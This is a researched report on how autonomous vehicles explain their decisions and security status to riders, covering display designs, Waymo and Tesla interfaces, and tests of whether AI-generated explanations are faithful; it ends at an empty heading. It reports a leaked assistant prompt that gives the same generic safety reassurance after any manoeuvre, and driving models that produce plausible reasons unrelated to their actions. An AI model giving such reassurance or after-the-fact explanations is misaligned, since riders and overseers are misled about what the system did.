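# Explaining autonomous vehicle decisions and security to the public through visual interfaces

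## What do people need to know about an autonomous vehicle, and who has to act?

In an autonomous vehicle, software does all the driving for at least part of a trip. It steers, brakes and chooses when to change lanes, but people in the cabin or at the kerb cannot see how it makes these choices. Researchers and manufacturers have tried to help them with visual explanations, meaning anything on a display that helps a person understand what the car perceives, what it plans to do, or why it has just done something. How useful an explanation is depends heavily on what the viewer can do, since some people in these cars must be ready to take the wheel within seconds, while others have no steering wheel.

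Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver, have made this an everyday matter in some cities. Waymo (2026), a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, reported 15 million rides in 2025 and, by February 2026, more than 400,000 a week in six US metropolitan areas. Digital Trends put the weekly figure at around 500,000 in July, and Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) put the number of US cities at 15 at the end of October. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reported that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had forecast more than a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, about twice the July figure.

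The most precise recent count covers only California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used the state regulator's data and found 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, or roughly 357,000 a week. Apollo Go, owned by the technology company Baidu, is the large operator in China and elsewhere. Baidu (2026) reported that the service had reached 30 cities by October and that its cars had driven about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. None of these figures is a count of individual people, and a commuter who rides twice a day adds dozens of rides a month to the total.

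### Who acts at each level

The usual scale for classifying these vehicles comes from SAE (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, by Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, covers the technical differences. For the public, the most important difference is who has to act when something goes wrong.

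| SAE level | Who watches the road | Who must act | What "intervening" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, throughout | The driver, with or without a warning | Steering or braking at once |
| 3 | The car, in limited conditions | The driver, when the car asks | Taking the wheel within a limited time |
| 4 | The car, in set conditions | The car, sometimes with remote staff | In a robotaxi, pressing a stop or help button |
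| 5 | The car, in all conditions | The car | As at Level 4 |

A Level 2 system steers and controls speed together while a human watches the road. In plain language this is driver assistance, although SAE uses that name for Level 1, where the system handles only steering or only speed. The driver has to correct the system's mistakes, including silent failures, which the car neither detects nor announces. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system despite its name. Its drivers have to be ready to intervene if the software makes a mistake (Ewing, 2026, *Tesla begins offering rides in a car without a steering wheel*).

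At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions and the driver may look away. The car issues a takeover request when the driver needs to take over. How much time and what kind of signal the driver needs is a research field in itself. If the car fails to detect its own error, it makes no request, and a driver who has been reading, as Level 3 allows, is poorly placed to notice the error. When Dong and colleagues surveyed the field, they found that very few private models had legal permission to use Level 3, under restrictions such as a top speed of 95 km/h.

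Nobody inside a Level 4 car has to act. If the car has a wheel, it may ask a person to take over, but the person can ignore the request and the car must then handle the situation itself. A Level 4 car drives itself only under certain conditions. Tesla's robotaxi app, for example, accepts only destinations inside a displayed service area. Level 5 would remove such limits. Dong and colleagues use "autonomous" only for Levels 4 and 5. Here it also includes Level 3, because a Level 3 driver may also stop watching the road and then depends on the car for information about it.

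The level describes the system in use, which may not be apparent from the car's exterior. Most of the vehicles that Texas has authorised Tesla to run without a driver are Model Y sport utility vehicles, according to Ewing. Private owners of the same model can subscribe to the supervised software. One person could therefore have to watch the road constantly while another, in a nearly identical car, has no duty at all. Telling people which situation they are in is about the most basic thing a display can do.

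### The Tesla Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, which removes the ambiguity about who has to act. Tesla began selling rides in it on September 3, 2026. Cybercabs are still rare. Ewing counted 45 among the 314 driverless vehicles that Tesla may operate in Texas, and at launch the public could ride in one only in Austin, according to BGR's *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (2026). Zoox, an Amazon company, also has a vehicle of this kind, a small van with no driver's seat, and US regulators gave it permission in July to use up to 2,500 of them.

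What can a rider do in such a car? Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes several options:

- If the problem is not immediately dangerous, the rider touches Pull Over on the touchscreen or makes the same request in the phone app. The car stops at the roadside as soon as it safely can, which may take longer on a highway.
- A physical Stop button between the dome lights also starts a pull-over. It ends the ride and connects the rider to Tesla's support staff, and Tesla reserves it for emergencies.
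- In imminent danger, or if the car ignores a request to pull over, the rider can pull the door lever fully upwards. This releases the door mechanically and causes the car to end the trip and stop in its lane. At highway speed the car might pull over instead.

Tesla warns that ending a trip improperly can itself cause an accident. Deciding whether to end one is fairly hard for the rider, because an odd manoeuvre and the start of a real emergency may feel alike from the seat. The touchscreen offers little help with this decision. Tesla lists trip progress, arrival time, climate, entertainment, vehicle warning symbols, door locks, airbag status and indicators for the cabin camera and microphone, but nothing about what the car has detected or is about to do.

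Other people can sometimes act on the rider's behalf. Ewing reports that staff in a command centre oversee Tesla's cars and can intervene when the software makes a mistake. After a crash, the car contacts support by itself. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* describes touchscreen controls for driving a Cybercab manually from inside, but these are for first responders, who must first call Tesla and show a badge.

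Remote help is routine. Hubbard found 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026 at which Waymo's remote team assisted a car, about 4 for every 100 rides. Passengers see fewer than that, because nearly half of Waymo's miles carried no rider. If the stops were spread evenly across all miles, a passenger was aboard for roughly 2 per 100 rides.

The buttons vary by operator. MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* describes a support button with a phone icon above the seat and a red SOS/Stop button beside it, both of which connect the rider to a control centre. In Waymo's newest vehicle, a rider can ask a voice assistant to request a pull-over. Digital Trends adds that the assistant has no access to the car's real-time driving data, so it seems unable to explain a sudden stop.

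### From sensors to movement

When a car approaches a bus at a stop, for example, its driving software works through a sequence of steps, and a display may show any one of them.

**Sensing.** Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Companies use different combinations of these sensors. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras and have no lidar, while Waymo's use lidar.

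Detection software uses the raw signals to identify the type and position of objects such as a bus, a parked car, or a pedestrian near the front of the bus.

**Prediction.** The software estimates what each object will do next. The pedestrian will probably step into the road.

**Planning.** It chooses a path and a speed to suit, such as slowing down and leaving more room on the left.

**Control.** The car carries out the plan by braking and turning the wheels.

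Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, use the three middle steps to classify what displays show. The distinction matters because each step can fail separately. Detection software may take a cyclist for a pedestrian or place an object slightly off its true position. Prediction software may have the right pedestrian in the right place and still be wrong about whether she will cross. A screen that outlines the pedestrian is evidence that detection worked. It tells the passenger nothing about whether the car expects her to cross or plans to brake. (Some developers train a single neural network to cover several of these steps, and the boundaries between them are then much less clean.)

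### Situation awareness, trust and reliance

A human who has to act needs to understand the same scene. Researchers call this situation awareness, and the standard account comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who divided it into three levels in 1995. At the lowest level, perception, the driver notices the bus at the kerb. At the second, comprehension, the driver realises that passengers are getting off and that the bus hides some of them. At the highest, projection, the driver anticipates that someone may walk out in front of the bus within a second or two.

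A Level 2 driver needs all of this continuously. A Level 3 driver may have none of it when a takeover request arrives and then has to build it up. Both also need to know about the car itself, for instance that it can no longer detect the lane markings, will have trouble at the next bend and may soon hand back control. A robotaxi passenger needs much less, perhaps only enough to judge whether a stop is normal and whether to call for help.

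People who know what is going on still need to judge how far to trust the car. In an influential 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See treated trust as an attitude, specifically a person's expectation that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. Trust calibration is the match between that attitude and the system's reliability in the current situation. A car that drives well on a dry motorway may drive badly through roadworks in low sun, so a fixed level of trust will be wrong some of the time.

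Overtrust is trust that exceeds a system's reliability, as when a Level 2 driver answers messages because the car handled the last hundred junctions. Undertrust is trust that falls short of it, as when a driver keeps switching off a system that would have prevented more crashes than it caused. Jansen and colleagues cite evidence of both among the public. In a 2024 study by Tennant and others, 65% of respondents had safety concerns about malfunctions, and in 2022 Liu and others found people who wrongly assumed that fully automated cars were already ready for the road. That assumption is now roughly true of robotaxis in Phoenix or Austin but false of nearly every car a person can buy, which probably makes the confusion worse.

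Trust is also distinct from reliance, which is what a person does. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Someone who tells an interviewer that they distrust robotaxis may still take one home because the last train has gone, and a tired driver may rely on a Level 2 system more than they trust it. Once a Cybercab is moving, the rider relies on it whether or not they trust it, so trust affects little beyond the choices to get in and to press Stop. Experiments that record only stated trust therefore don't show how much people rely on the car, and judging whether trust is well calibrated also requires measuring the car's reliability.

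### Faults and attacks

All of this assumes that no one has made the car act against its makers' intentions. A safety fault, such as a failed sensor or a software error, is unintended, while a security breach occurs when an adversary tampers with the vehicle's computers, sensors or connections.

A fault and an attack may look the same to a passenger. When a power cut darkened traffic signals in the San Francisco Bay Area, Waymo cars stopped at intersections for long periods, although no one had attacked them. Teslarati described videos of the cars with their hazard lights flashing while traffic backed up. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* describes a similar response by design, in which a car with connectivity or hardware trouble flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over. A passenger who sees those lights cannot tell whether a modem has failed or someone is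 jamming the signal.

Unlike a broken part, an attacker can wait for the worst moment, adapt when engineers respond, and target many cars at once. An intruder might also alter the screen that is supposed to report the problem, or cut the connection that a support call depends on. The Cybercab's door lever works mechanically, even without power, but stopping the car still depends on the car's own systems. A vehicle's security status, meaning what is known about whether anyone has tampered with it, is therefore harder to display honestly than a flat tyre.

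### Where information can appear

Vehicles offer a handful of places for any of this information:

- The **instrument cluster** sits behind the steering wheel, where drivers already look for speed and warning lights.
- The **centre screen** has more room, but a driver has to look away from the road to read it. In a robotaxi it is often the main display.
- A **head-up display** projects a small image into the driver's line of sight.
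- An **augmented-reality windscreen** places graphics over the real scene, so that an outline appears around the actual pedestrian. Much of the research on it uses simulations; Jansen and colleagues, for example, laid their graphics over recorded driving videos.
- A **light strip** or other ambient lighting in the cabin can signal a direction or a change of state to someone who is not reading a screen.
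- A **phone** can reach a passenger before the car arrives and after the ride ends.
- The **vehicle exterior** can carry an external display, which may be lights, symbols or text for other road users.

Operators already combine several interfaces. The Cybercab's front light bar changes colour at pick-up, and the rider checks the app to see which colour belongs to their ride. Waymo's new cabin has three screens, and what they show depends on where people sit. A passenger alone in the back gets the full ride controls, while the other screens switch to simple trip information or ambient media. Waymo has also added a Calm Mode that dims the interface and shows only essential trip details.

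## What can a display show about the car's decisions?

A cabin screen can show the same moment quite differently, depending on which step of the driving software supplies the picture. Suppose a robotaxi is waiting at a junction with a delivery van in the lane to its left. The light turns green, but the car stays still because a cyclist is crossing from the left against her red light. The van blocks the passenger's view of her, so the passenger sees a green light and an empty road, while a driver behind has started to honk. A sensor on the car's front corner has a clear view past the van, and the software has detected the cyclist, predicted that she will cross the car's lane and kept the brakes on.

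Here is what six kinds of visual explanation would contain at that moment.

| Display | Stage it draws on | Content at the green light | Does it answer "why are we not moving?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | Detection | The van, other cars and a cyclist beyond the van | Partly: the passenger has to connect the cyclist with the stop |
| Predicted movements | Prediction | An arrow from the cyclist across the car's lane | Nearly |
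| Planned path | Planning | A path that ends at the stop line | No |
| Stated reason | Planning, plus the detection or prediction behind the stop | "Waiting for cyclist" | Yes |
| Attention heatmap | The inside of a neural network | A glow on the cyclist, the traffic light and perhaps the van | No |
| Confidence signal | Any stage | A nearly full bar | No |

### Detected objects

Detection software lists objects, giving each a type such as car or cyclist, a position, a size, and usually a score for how well the sensor data fit that type. A display can draw a box or outline at each position, or place a ready-made model of a car there. In semantic segmentation, a neural network assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class, and the display tints each class a different colour. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler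 and colleagues (2022) coloured pedestrians and cyclists red, other vehicles blue and signposts yellow on a simulated augmented-reality windscreen.

When the display shows no shape for an object, that is harder to interpret than a shape in the right place, because the detector may have missed the object or the designers may have left out distant objects and anything the car can safely ignore. Colley and colleagues assumed that viewers would take a missing highlight for a missed detection, so they proposed highlighting every object relevant to the driving.

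The viewpoint also limits what a display can show. Colley and colleagues ran their segmentation on a video they had filmed with a phone from the passenger seat. At the green light, that method would tint the van blue and show no cyclist, because the van would block the phone's view as well as the passenger's. To show her, a display must use the car's own sensor data, either on a screen with a virtual viewpoint above the car or as an outline over the side of the van.

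### Predicted movements

Colley and colleagues showed predictions by drawing a circle above each pedestrian or cyclist. The circle was dark blue if an existing neural network predicted that the person would cross, light blue if it predicted that they would stay on the pavement, and yellow if the prediction was unclear. No comparable method that used only cameras existed for other vehicles, so they used video-editing software to draw a chain of arrows by hand along each vehicle's likely path.

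An arrow showing the cyclist's predicted path across the car's lane nearly explains the wait, since the passenger can see that the two paths would meet. The passenger still has to infer that this is why the car is waiting. The prediction can also be wrong. If the cyclist stops before entering the car's lane, waiting for her may still have been sensible. A lay viewer can't judge from one wrong prediction whether the predictions are generally reliable.

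### Planned path

A display usually draws the car's planned path as a line or a band on the road ahead, but not its planned speed. People can easily confuse this path with the route, which is the sequence of streets to the destination. The route rarely changes, while the planned path covers only the next few seconds and the software revises it constantly.

At the green light, the displayed path ends at the stop line. The passenger can conclude that the car is staying put on purpose, but not why. If the path continued through the junction, the passenger still would not know whether the car would follow it now or in ten seconds.

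The path also looks the same whether the stop is right or wrong. If there is no cyclist and the software has misread the green light as red, the path still ends at the line. A display of detected objects that included traffic lights would show a red light, and a passenger who could see that the real one was green would have good reason to suspect a mistake.

### Stated reason

A stated reason is an icon or a few words, such as "Waiting for cyclist". In the simplest version, the planner records which object or traffic rule is holding up the car, and the display looks up a matching phrase. A language model could also write the sentence, but this allows more errors. Only a stated reason directly tells the passenger why the car is behaving as it is. *Why Not Explain?*, a study with 101 participants, found that explanations naming a cause improved people's understanding when they assessed driving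 behaviour.

Short text usually gives one reason for a stop when several apply. For example, text that mentions only a cyclist won't explain why the car is still waiting after she passes if a pedestrian has stepped out behind her. Text alone also doesn't show where the cyclist is. A label next to her shape on the screen does, but the match between label and shape doesn't confirm that the software identified her correctly, because both come from the same detection. If the software had mistaken a drifting plastic bag for a cyclist, the label and the shape would still match. Whether the text names the real cause of the stop is a separate and harder question.

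### Attention heatmap

Some driving software uses a single neural network to turn camera images into steering or speed commands, so there may be no list of objects to draw. Engineers can still estimate how much each part of an image influenced the output. They can cover a part and measure how the output changes, or map the network's attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much each region contributes. The result is a heatmap, typically with the most influential regions in red. Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019), in *I Drive — You Trust*, mention an analysis of this kind, in which Bojarski and others examined the image features a driving network had learned.

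Heatmaps are mainly useful to engineers, who might discover that a network is steering by a hedge instead of the lane markings. For a passenger the colours are ambiguous, because most heatmaps show how strong an influence was but not its direction. A green traffic light and a cyclist may both be marked in red, even though the light pushes the network towards setting off and the cyclist pushes it towards staying. The word "attention" adds to the confusion because it suggests that the network has looked at the cyclist and understood the danger.

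### Confidence signal

Neural networks generally attach a score to each output, such as 0.93 for "cyclist". A display can show these scores as a colour, a bar or a symbol. Colley and colleagues shaded their arrows from blue to pink, with blue for paths the software was more certain of. Developers have to check the scores against test data, and may have to correct them, because a network that gives a score of 0.93 is not necessarily right 93 times out of 100.

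Other researchers have used a single signal for the whole system. Helldin and others displayed bars for how well the car could keep operating, and trust fell. Beller and others used a simple human-like symbol that appeared when the system reached its limits, and trust rose. Colley and colleagues object that signals like these don't let people identify where the uncertainty comes from. The passenger at the green light can't tell from a full bar whether the software is confident that a cyclist is there, that she will cross, or that waiting is the right response. Colouring the cyclist's outline would at least tie the confidence to an object.

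### What people needed after a surprise

Wiegand and colleagues investigated which elements people need in an explanation when a Level 4 or 5 car does something for no obvious reason. They first compared the mental models of experts and ordinary users, meaning their ideas of how the system works. Their target was the ordinary user's model plus the key parts that experts add. They used eight interviews and a study with 16 users to build this target model and evaluate a prototype screen that explained the car's behaviour afterwards.

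Participants could choose among nine parts of the screen:

- the objects that the car had recognised
- the predicted movement of those objects
- the car's own predicted movement
- its travel route
- symbols for its sensors
- the range of those sensors
- the surrounding environment
- infrastructure
- context information

The recognised objects and their predicted movement were the most important for understanding the situation. At the green light, these would be the cyclist and the arrow showing her predicted movement. This ranking is tentative because the study had only 16 participants. Their situation awareness also increased significantly after they saw the explanation, but some increase was likely because they had just received more information about a puzzling scene. The explanation consisted of abstract graphics, so the study doesn't show whether a line of text would have worked as well.

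The larger study by Colley and colleagues suggests the opposite about predictions. They recruited 216 people online and randomly assigned each to one of eight versions of a video showing a ride through a busy city centre. Together, the versions covered every combination of detected objects, predictions and planned path, including none of them. Participants rated the prediction graphics worse than the others.

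The results may differ because the tasks did. Participants in the smaller study wanted to understand a particular decision. Those in the larger one watched an ordinary ride with people walking along the street and crossing it, and the display showed predictions for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles alike. An arrow on the one cyclist holding up the car may well help even if marks over everyone irritate, though neither study tested this directly. The larger study also used some hand-drawn predictions, so its participants were judging an illustration of prediction rather than the output of a working system.

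### Waymo's rider screen

Waymo's displays have shown both detected objects and reasons for the car's actions since at least 2017. *Here's the First Look Inside Waymo's Self-Driving Minivans* (Korosec, 2017) described two screens on the backs of the headrests with a live view of the route, pedestrians, other vehicles and objects in the road. When the car stopped for someone about to cross, the message "yielding to pedestrians" appeared near the bottom of the screen, and the crosswalk could light up. Before a right turn, the view swung to the left to imitate a human driver checking for traffic.

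Ryan Powell, who led Waymo's research and design for riders, explained many of the drawing choices in Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*. The car's planned path is green. The display draws pedestrians and cyclists with actual lidar points, because riders liked to see arms and legs moving in real time. Wheelchairs and crutches are visible too. A white underline marks a pedestrian and a blue one a cyclist, which shows that the software can distinguish them. The display includes buildings to help riders work out where they are, but the designers dimmed them.

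Waymo's display shows nearby vehicles as plain blue rectangles. Waymo first tried drawing them from lidar points too, but laser pulses reflect only off the sides that face the car. The vehicles looked half finished, almost like an error, and the designers feared that riders would doubt the technology. The rectangle is therefore further from the raw data than the picture it replaced. That seems fair if the software has worked out where the whole vehicle is. But the rectangle would look the same if the sensors had barely detected the vehicle, and a rider couldn't tell the difference.

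The messages appear in what Powell calls a status layer. Waymo (2019) gave the example of a car that has stopped for longer than usual. A rider who looks up sees the simplified sensor view, which is always on, and a phrase giving the reason for the stop. This would be close to ideal for the passenger at the green light. The screen could show a cyclist underlined in blue, a green path and a message that the car is waiting for her. Powell also describes a sound that plays when, for example, the car brakes suddenly for something the passenger can't see.

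Waymo has since added a warning for when riders get out of the car, a moment when they do have to act. Electrek (2023) reported that sounds and a visual cue alert them if a cyclist or another road user is approaching the door. The detected object matters here because of what the rider is about to do, and the explanation also serves as an instruction to wait.

### The Ojai redesign

The Ojai is a four-seat minivan that Waymo is building with Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) reported in May that selected riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix would be the first to ride in it. In July, Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) presented the minivan's new screens as the first major design update in years.

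Waymo's emphasis has moved towards comfort, and it now describes a "lean-back" ride with key trip information, easier music playback and a menu for cabin controls. Waymo doesn't mention the live sensor view or messages about why the car has stopped in the announcement. It may still offer both, since product announcements usually focus on what is new. But it is unclear what passengers see at the green light if their screen is in Calm Mode or showing only media, and an explanation on someone else's screen is of limited use to them.

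### Asking Gemini why the car braked

The Ojai's voice assistant is Google's Gemini, and it lacks real-time driving data. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) announced its arrival in August. Waymo says the assistant runs independently of the Waymo Driver, the company's driving software.

When a rider asks why the car braked, Gemini therefore has no record of the cyclist, the prediction or the braking command. It can offer general information, such as that Waymo's cars yield to cyclists, but it can't tell whether a cyclist was there. Any specific answer would be a guess, and riders could easily mistake it for a report of what happened because it would come fluently from a voice inside the car.

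Wong's *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt* published an early set of instructions for the assistant, found in the code of Waymo's phone app before the feature's release. Under these instructions, the assistant must not explain, confirm, deny or comment on what the car is doing in real time. It must politely decline and move on to a general statement about safety. If a nervous rider remarks that something seemed close, the sample reply is that the Waymo Driver sees all around the vehicle and keeps a safe distance. The released version may differ, and a Waymo spokesperson said at the time that some features being tested might never reach riders.

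Refusing is better than inventing a reason, so the ban makes sense for an assistant without the data. The reassurance is harder to defend, because the rider would hear the same words after a well-judged stop as after a serious mistake. Sending the rider to the screen would be more useful, because it may show the driving software's own message. The instructions do this for the music volume and the route map, and they list a three-dimensional perception view called CarView among the screen's functions. None of the sample replies about driving that Wong published mentions CarView.

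Waymo could also let the assistant read out the current status message. This wouldn't require giving it control over the steering or brakes, and the two systems could otherwise stay separate. The assistant's answer would only be as good as the message, but that is better than no answer.

### Tesla's driving view

In the Model Y manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a touchscreen view of the road for the supervising driver. It shows detected vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs and bicycles, and the driver can enlarge it to fill the screen. Highlighted objects are priorities that the system is "actively controlling for". The highlight links an object to the car's behaviour, which a plain view of detected objects does not do. If the car stayed still at a green light and the screen highlighted a cyclist, the driver could mostly tell why without any text.

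Tesla also warns that the screen may not show everything the software takes into account, since the system uses camera data that is not displayed. A highlight is therefore evidence that the software is responding to an object, but viewers can't conclude anything from a missing highlight or object. A driver who sees a child at the kerb but not on the screen can't tell whether the software has missed the child, and has to be ready to act as if it had.

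Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* support page says the display shows the planned path as a blue line, with blue arrows in the lane when the car slows for traffic ahead. The Model S manual's edition adds that the car displays a message when it takes an action on the highway, such as changing lanes, but Tesla does not promise there that the message will give a reason. The blue line is a poor reason to look away from the road, even for a second, because Tesla tells drivers never to predict where the system will stop or continue at an intersection and concedes that its behaviour may look inconsistent to them.

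Tesla's guide for Cybercab riders lists no such view.

### What Apollo Go's riders found missing

For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people in China who had recently taken robotaxis, 16 of them with Apollo Go, and recorded their own experience of 22 rides in three cities. They found the existing explanations minimal and repetitive. Riders wanted to know why the car had braked hard or stood still for a long time, which is similar to the green-light question.

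Deng and He recruited their interviewees, all aged 19 to 29, through social media and personal referrals, so the sample can't show how common the complaint is. But the complaint comes from people who had paid for real rides, whereas much of the research on displays relies on simulations and video. A message that only repeats that the car is driving carefully would presumably not have satisfied these riders.

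### Products and research designs compared

Waymo and Tesla both show detected objects and the car's own path. Neither company describes showing where other road users are likely to go, although this was one of the two elements that mattered most to participants in a study by Wiegand and colleagues. Waymo's messages give some of this information, since "yielding to pedestrians" implies that the pedestrians are going to cross. Tesla's highlights imply something similar, but less clearly.

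Both companies' descriptions also omit confidence signals and heatmaps. Heatmaps are of little use to a lay viewer. The likely reason for leaving out confidence signals is the same one that led designers to replace the half-finished vehicles. That lidar drawing was accurate but looked like an error, and a bar that dips whenever the software is unsure could give the same impression.

Many research designs assume an augmented-reality windscreen, so the viewer doesn't have to match a screen to the street, whereas the products use ordinary screens. An ordinary screen is arguably better for showing a cyclist hidden behind a van, because it can show the junction from an angle that nobody in the car has.

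The products are ahead of some of the research in stating reasons for the car's actions. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, tested designs with 74 people over three days. In several of the conditions, participants rated a display and an algorithm proposed new settings in response. Seven of the 16 settings switched elements on or off, including segmentation, pedestrians' intentions, the paths of other vehicles, the car's own path and cars hidden behind buildings. The other nine adjusted size or transparency. None of the settings added a reason for what the car was doing, so neither the participants nor the algorithm could have arrived at the kind of message that Waymo was already showing in 2017.

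## Is the explanation on the screen the real reason?

Suppose the screen at the green light shows the cyclist beyond the van, with the message "Waiting for cyclist". The screen shows the scene accurately, and waiting for her is sensible, but the car may be waiting for a different reason. Its driving network may have learned from recordings of human drivers that a car usually stays put while the vehicle beside it does, and the van hasn't moved. In that case the cyclist has no effect on the decision, and the car would have pulled away if the van had, even with her still there.

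A faithful explanation reports what caused the decision. The message in this example is only plausible, because it gives a reason a good driver would have had. The passenger cannot tell the difference, since the car does the right thing either way. The mistake becomes dangerous at a later junction if a cyclist is crossing when the vehicle in the next lane sets off.

### Separate stages and single networks

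The risk of this kind of error depends on the design of the driving software. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes an industry moving from modular software, which handles detection, prediction and planning separately, to end-to-end networks, which handle all three together.

A modular planner works from a list of objects, so it can't respond to a cyclist who isn't on the list. A display that uses the same list shows what information the planner had, but not which objects mattered, because the list also includes objects that may not have affected the decision, such as parked cars. Engineers can test whether the cyclist mattered by deleting her from the list and running the planner again. If the car would now set off, she was the reason it stopped.

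An end-to-end network needs no such list. Developers can add an output that draws boxes or generates a sentence, but this output may pick out every cyclist on the road while the one that steers and brakes responds to something else. In the research model OmniDrive, the planning component doesn't receive the model's written reasoning at all. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, left it out of their tests for this reason. Its text and its path may still have causes in common, because both depend on the same camera images, but the path would be the same if the text were nonsense. (An attacker who falsifies the display is a separate problem.)

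### Learning to explain from human descriptions

Early text generators learned from explanations written by people. In Berkeley DeepDrive-X (BDD-X), a 2018 collection of driving videos, each human-written explanation pairs an action with a justification. *X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes later models, such as ADAPT and DriveGPT4, that generate both parts of the explanation from a driving video.

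Training on such data rewards a model for producing the sentence a person would have written about the video, so a close match to the human explanation is not evidence about what controls the car. Human explanations are also fairly predictable. Zadeh and colleagues used several language models together to sort the BDD-X explanations into 32 kinds of driving situation, matching human labels 91% of the time, and found that the explanations reuse a small set of grammatical patterns. A model that recognises the situation can therefore produce a sensible explanation without access to the decision.

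NVIDIA found further faults in the datasets that followed. Some of the reasons given for driving decisions were vague advice to be cautious, and others were sunny weather or wide roads. Some labellers had seen the whole clip and named events that happened after the decision and so could not have caused it.

### A language model that explains another network

The simplest modern approach is to have a general-purpose language model explain what the driving software has done. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) built a simulated taxi that works this way. They published their prompts, so readers can trace a sentence of the explanation back to its source.

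The taxi drives along a city street with one lane in each direction, and its passenger can ask for a fast ride, a comfortable ride or a stop. Braoui and colleagues trained the driving network by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. Once a second, the network chooses a speed change between −3 and +3 metres per second. It has eight inputs: the passenger's request, the car's speed, the speed limit, the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, the distance and colour of the next traffic light, and the distance to the nearest pedestrian who is crossing the street.

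An explanation then takes four steps:

1. The software turns the network's choice into a short phrase, such as slowing down.
2. A separate function summarises the surroundings in words and leaves out objects more than 50 metres away.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini compares the phrase and the summary with the passenger's request and decides whether the car seems to be going against it.
4. If so, the same model generates one or two sentences. The prompt asks for "the most safety-relevant nearby reason" in a friendly and reassuring tone.

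These steps give the language model no information about why the network slowed the car. The language model picks the most important hazard nearby and presents it as the cause. In one sample, the passenger had asked for speed, the car slowed, and the text gave an upcoming traffic light as the reason. That is quite likely true, since the light is among the network's inputs. But if a slow car ahead had been the cause, the light would still have been in the summary, and the language model could have produced the same sentence.

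In another sample, the car sped up during a comfortable ride, and the text gave the reason as merging smoothly with traffic ahead. The road has one lane in each direction and the network controls only speed, so the car could not have been merging. Perhaps "merging" meant closing the gap to the car in front, but a passenger would reasonably look for a merge.

An explanation can be faithful without being literal. Braoui and colleagues had trouble getting the network to stop reliably at red lights, so they made the simulator place an invisible vehicle at the stop line whenever a light turned yellow or red. The network then stops much as it would behind another car. It is still right to tell the passenger "Stopping for the red light", because the light triggers the placement of the invisible vehicle.

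The researchers judged the explanations only qualitatively. With eight inputs, it would be easy to test them directly by setting the light to green, moving the invisible vehicle out of the way and checking whether the network still slows the car.

### Driving models that reason in text first

In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, the text comes before the decision. Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model, a single system that takes in camera images, generates text and plans the car's movement. It uses the images and the car's recent motion to generate a short "chain of causation" linking something in the scene to a driving decision. A further component then uses this text, along with other inputs, to produce a path for roughly the next six seconds. NVIDIA reports that the whole process took 99 milliseconds in road tests.

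This order allows the sentence to influence the driving. NVIDIA also reports that planning accuracy in difficult cases improved by up to 12% over a version that produced only paths, and that reinforcement learning raised the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. Neither figure shows that a particular sentence caused a particular manoeuvre. The model could compute the path almost entirely from the images and the car's own speed, with little use of the text.

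### Changing the cause to test the explanation

The basic test is to change the supposed cause and leave everything else alone. Researchers might erase the cyclist from the camera images and run the model again. If the car now sets off and the text no longer mentions her, the original explanation passes. If the car still waits but the text switches to another reason, the text changed with the scene and the decision didn't. This can happen even if the original explanation was accurate, if there were two good reasons to wait and the researchers removed only one.

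If removing a cyclist from the images changes both the text and the driving, the text still may not have influenced the driving, because the removal could have changed each independently. To check for that influence, researchers edit the text but not the images, for instance by telling the model that the lane is clear, and see whether the driving changes. This check matters for models like Alpamayo-R1, whose developers present the text as part of the decision. A message that only repeats a modular planner's record can be completely faithful even though it has no influence on the driving.

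Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a dataset of about 50,000 driving samples with written reasoning, then trained versions of several models with different information missing. Removing the reasoning made little difference to planning scores, while removing the car's speed, past movement and navigation data caused large drops. A version with no images and no reasoning matched or beat the full one. The researchers concluded that the reasoning was a by-product of training and played no real part in planning.

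The models' training data may have encouraged this. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations after seeing the path that a human driver went on to take, so the models learned from reasons that another model had composed after the fact. The comparison is also between separately trained models. It shows that a model can learn to plan without written reasoning, but it doesn't quite show that a model with reasoning ignores it.

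### What happened when researchers edited the reasons

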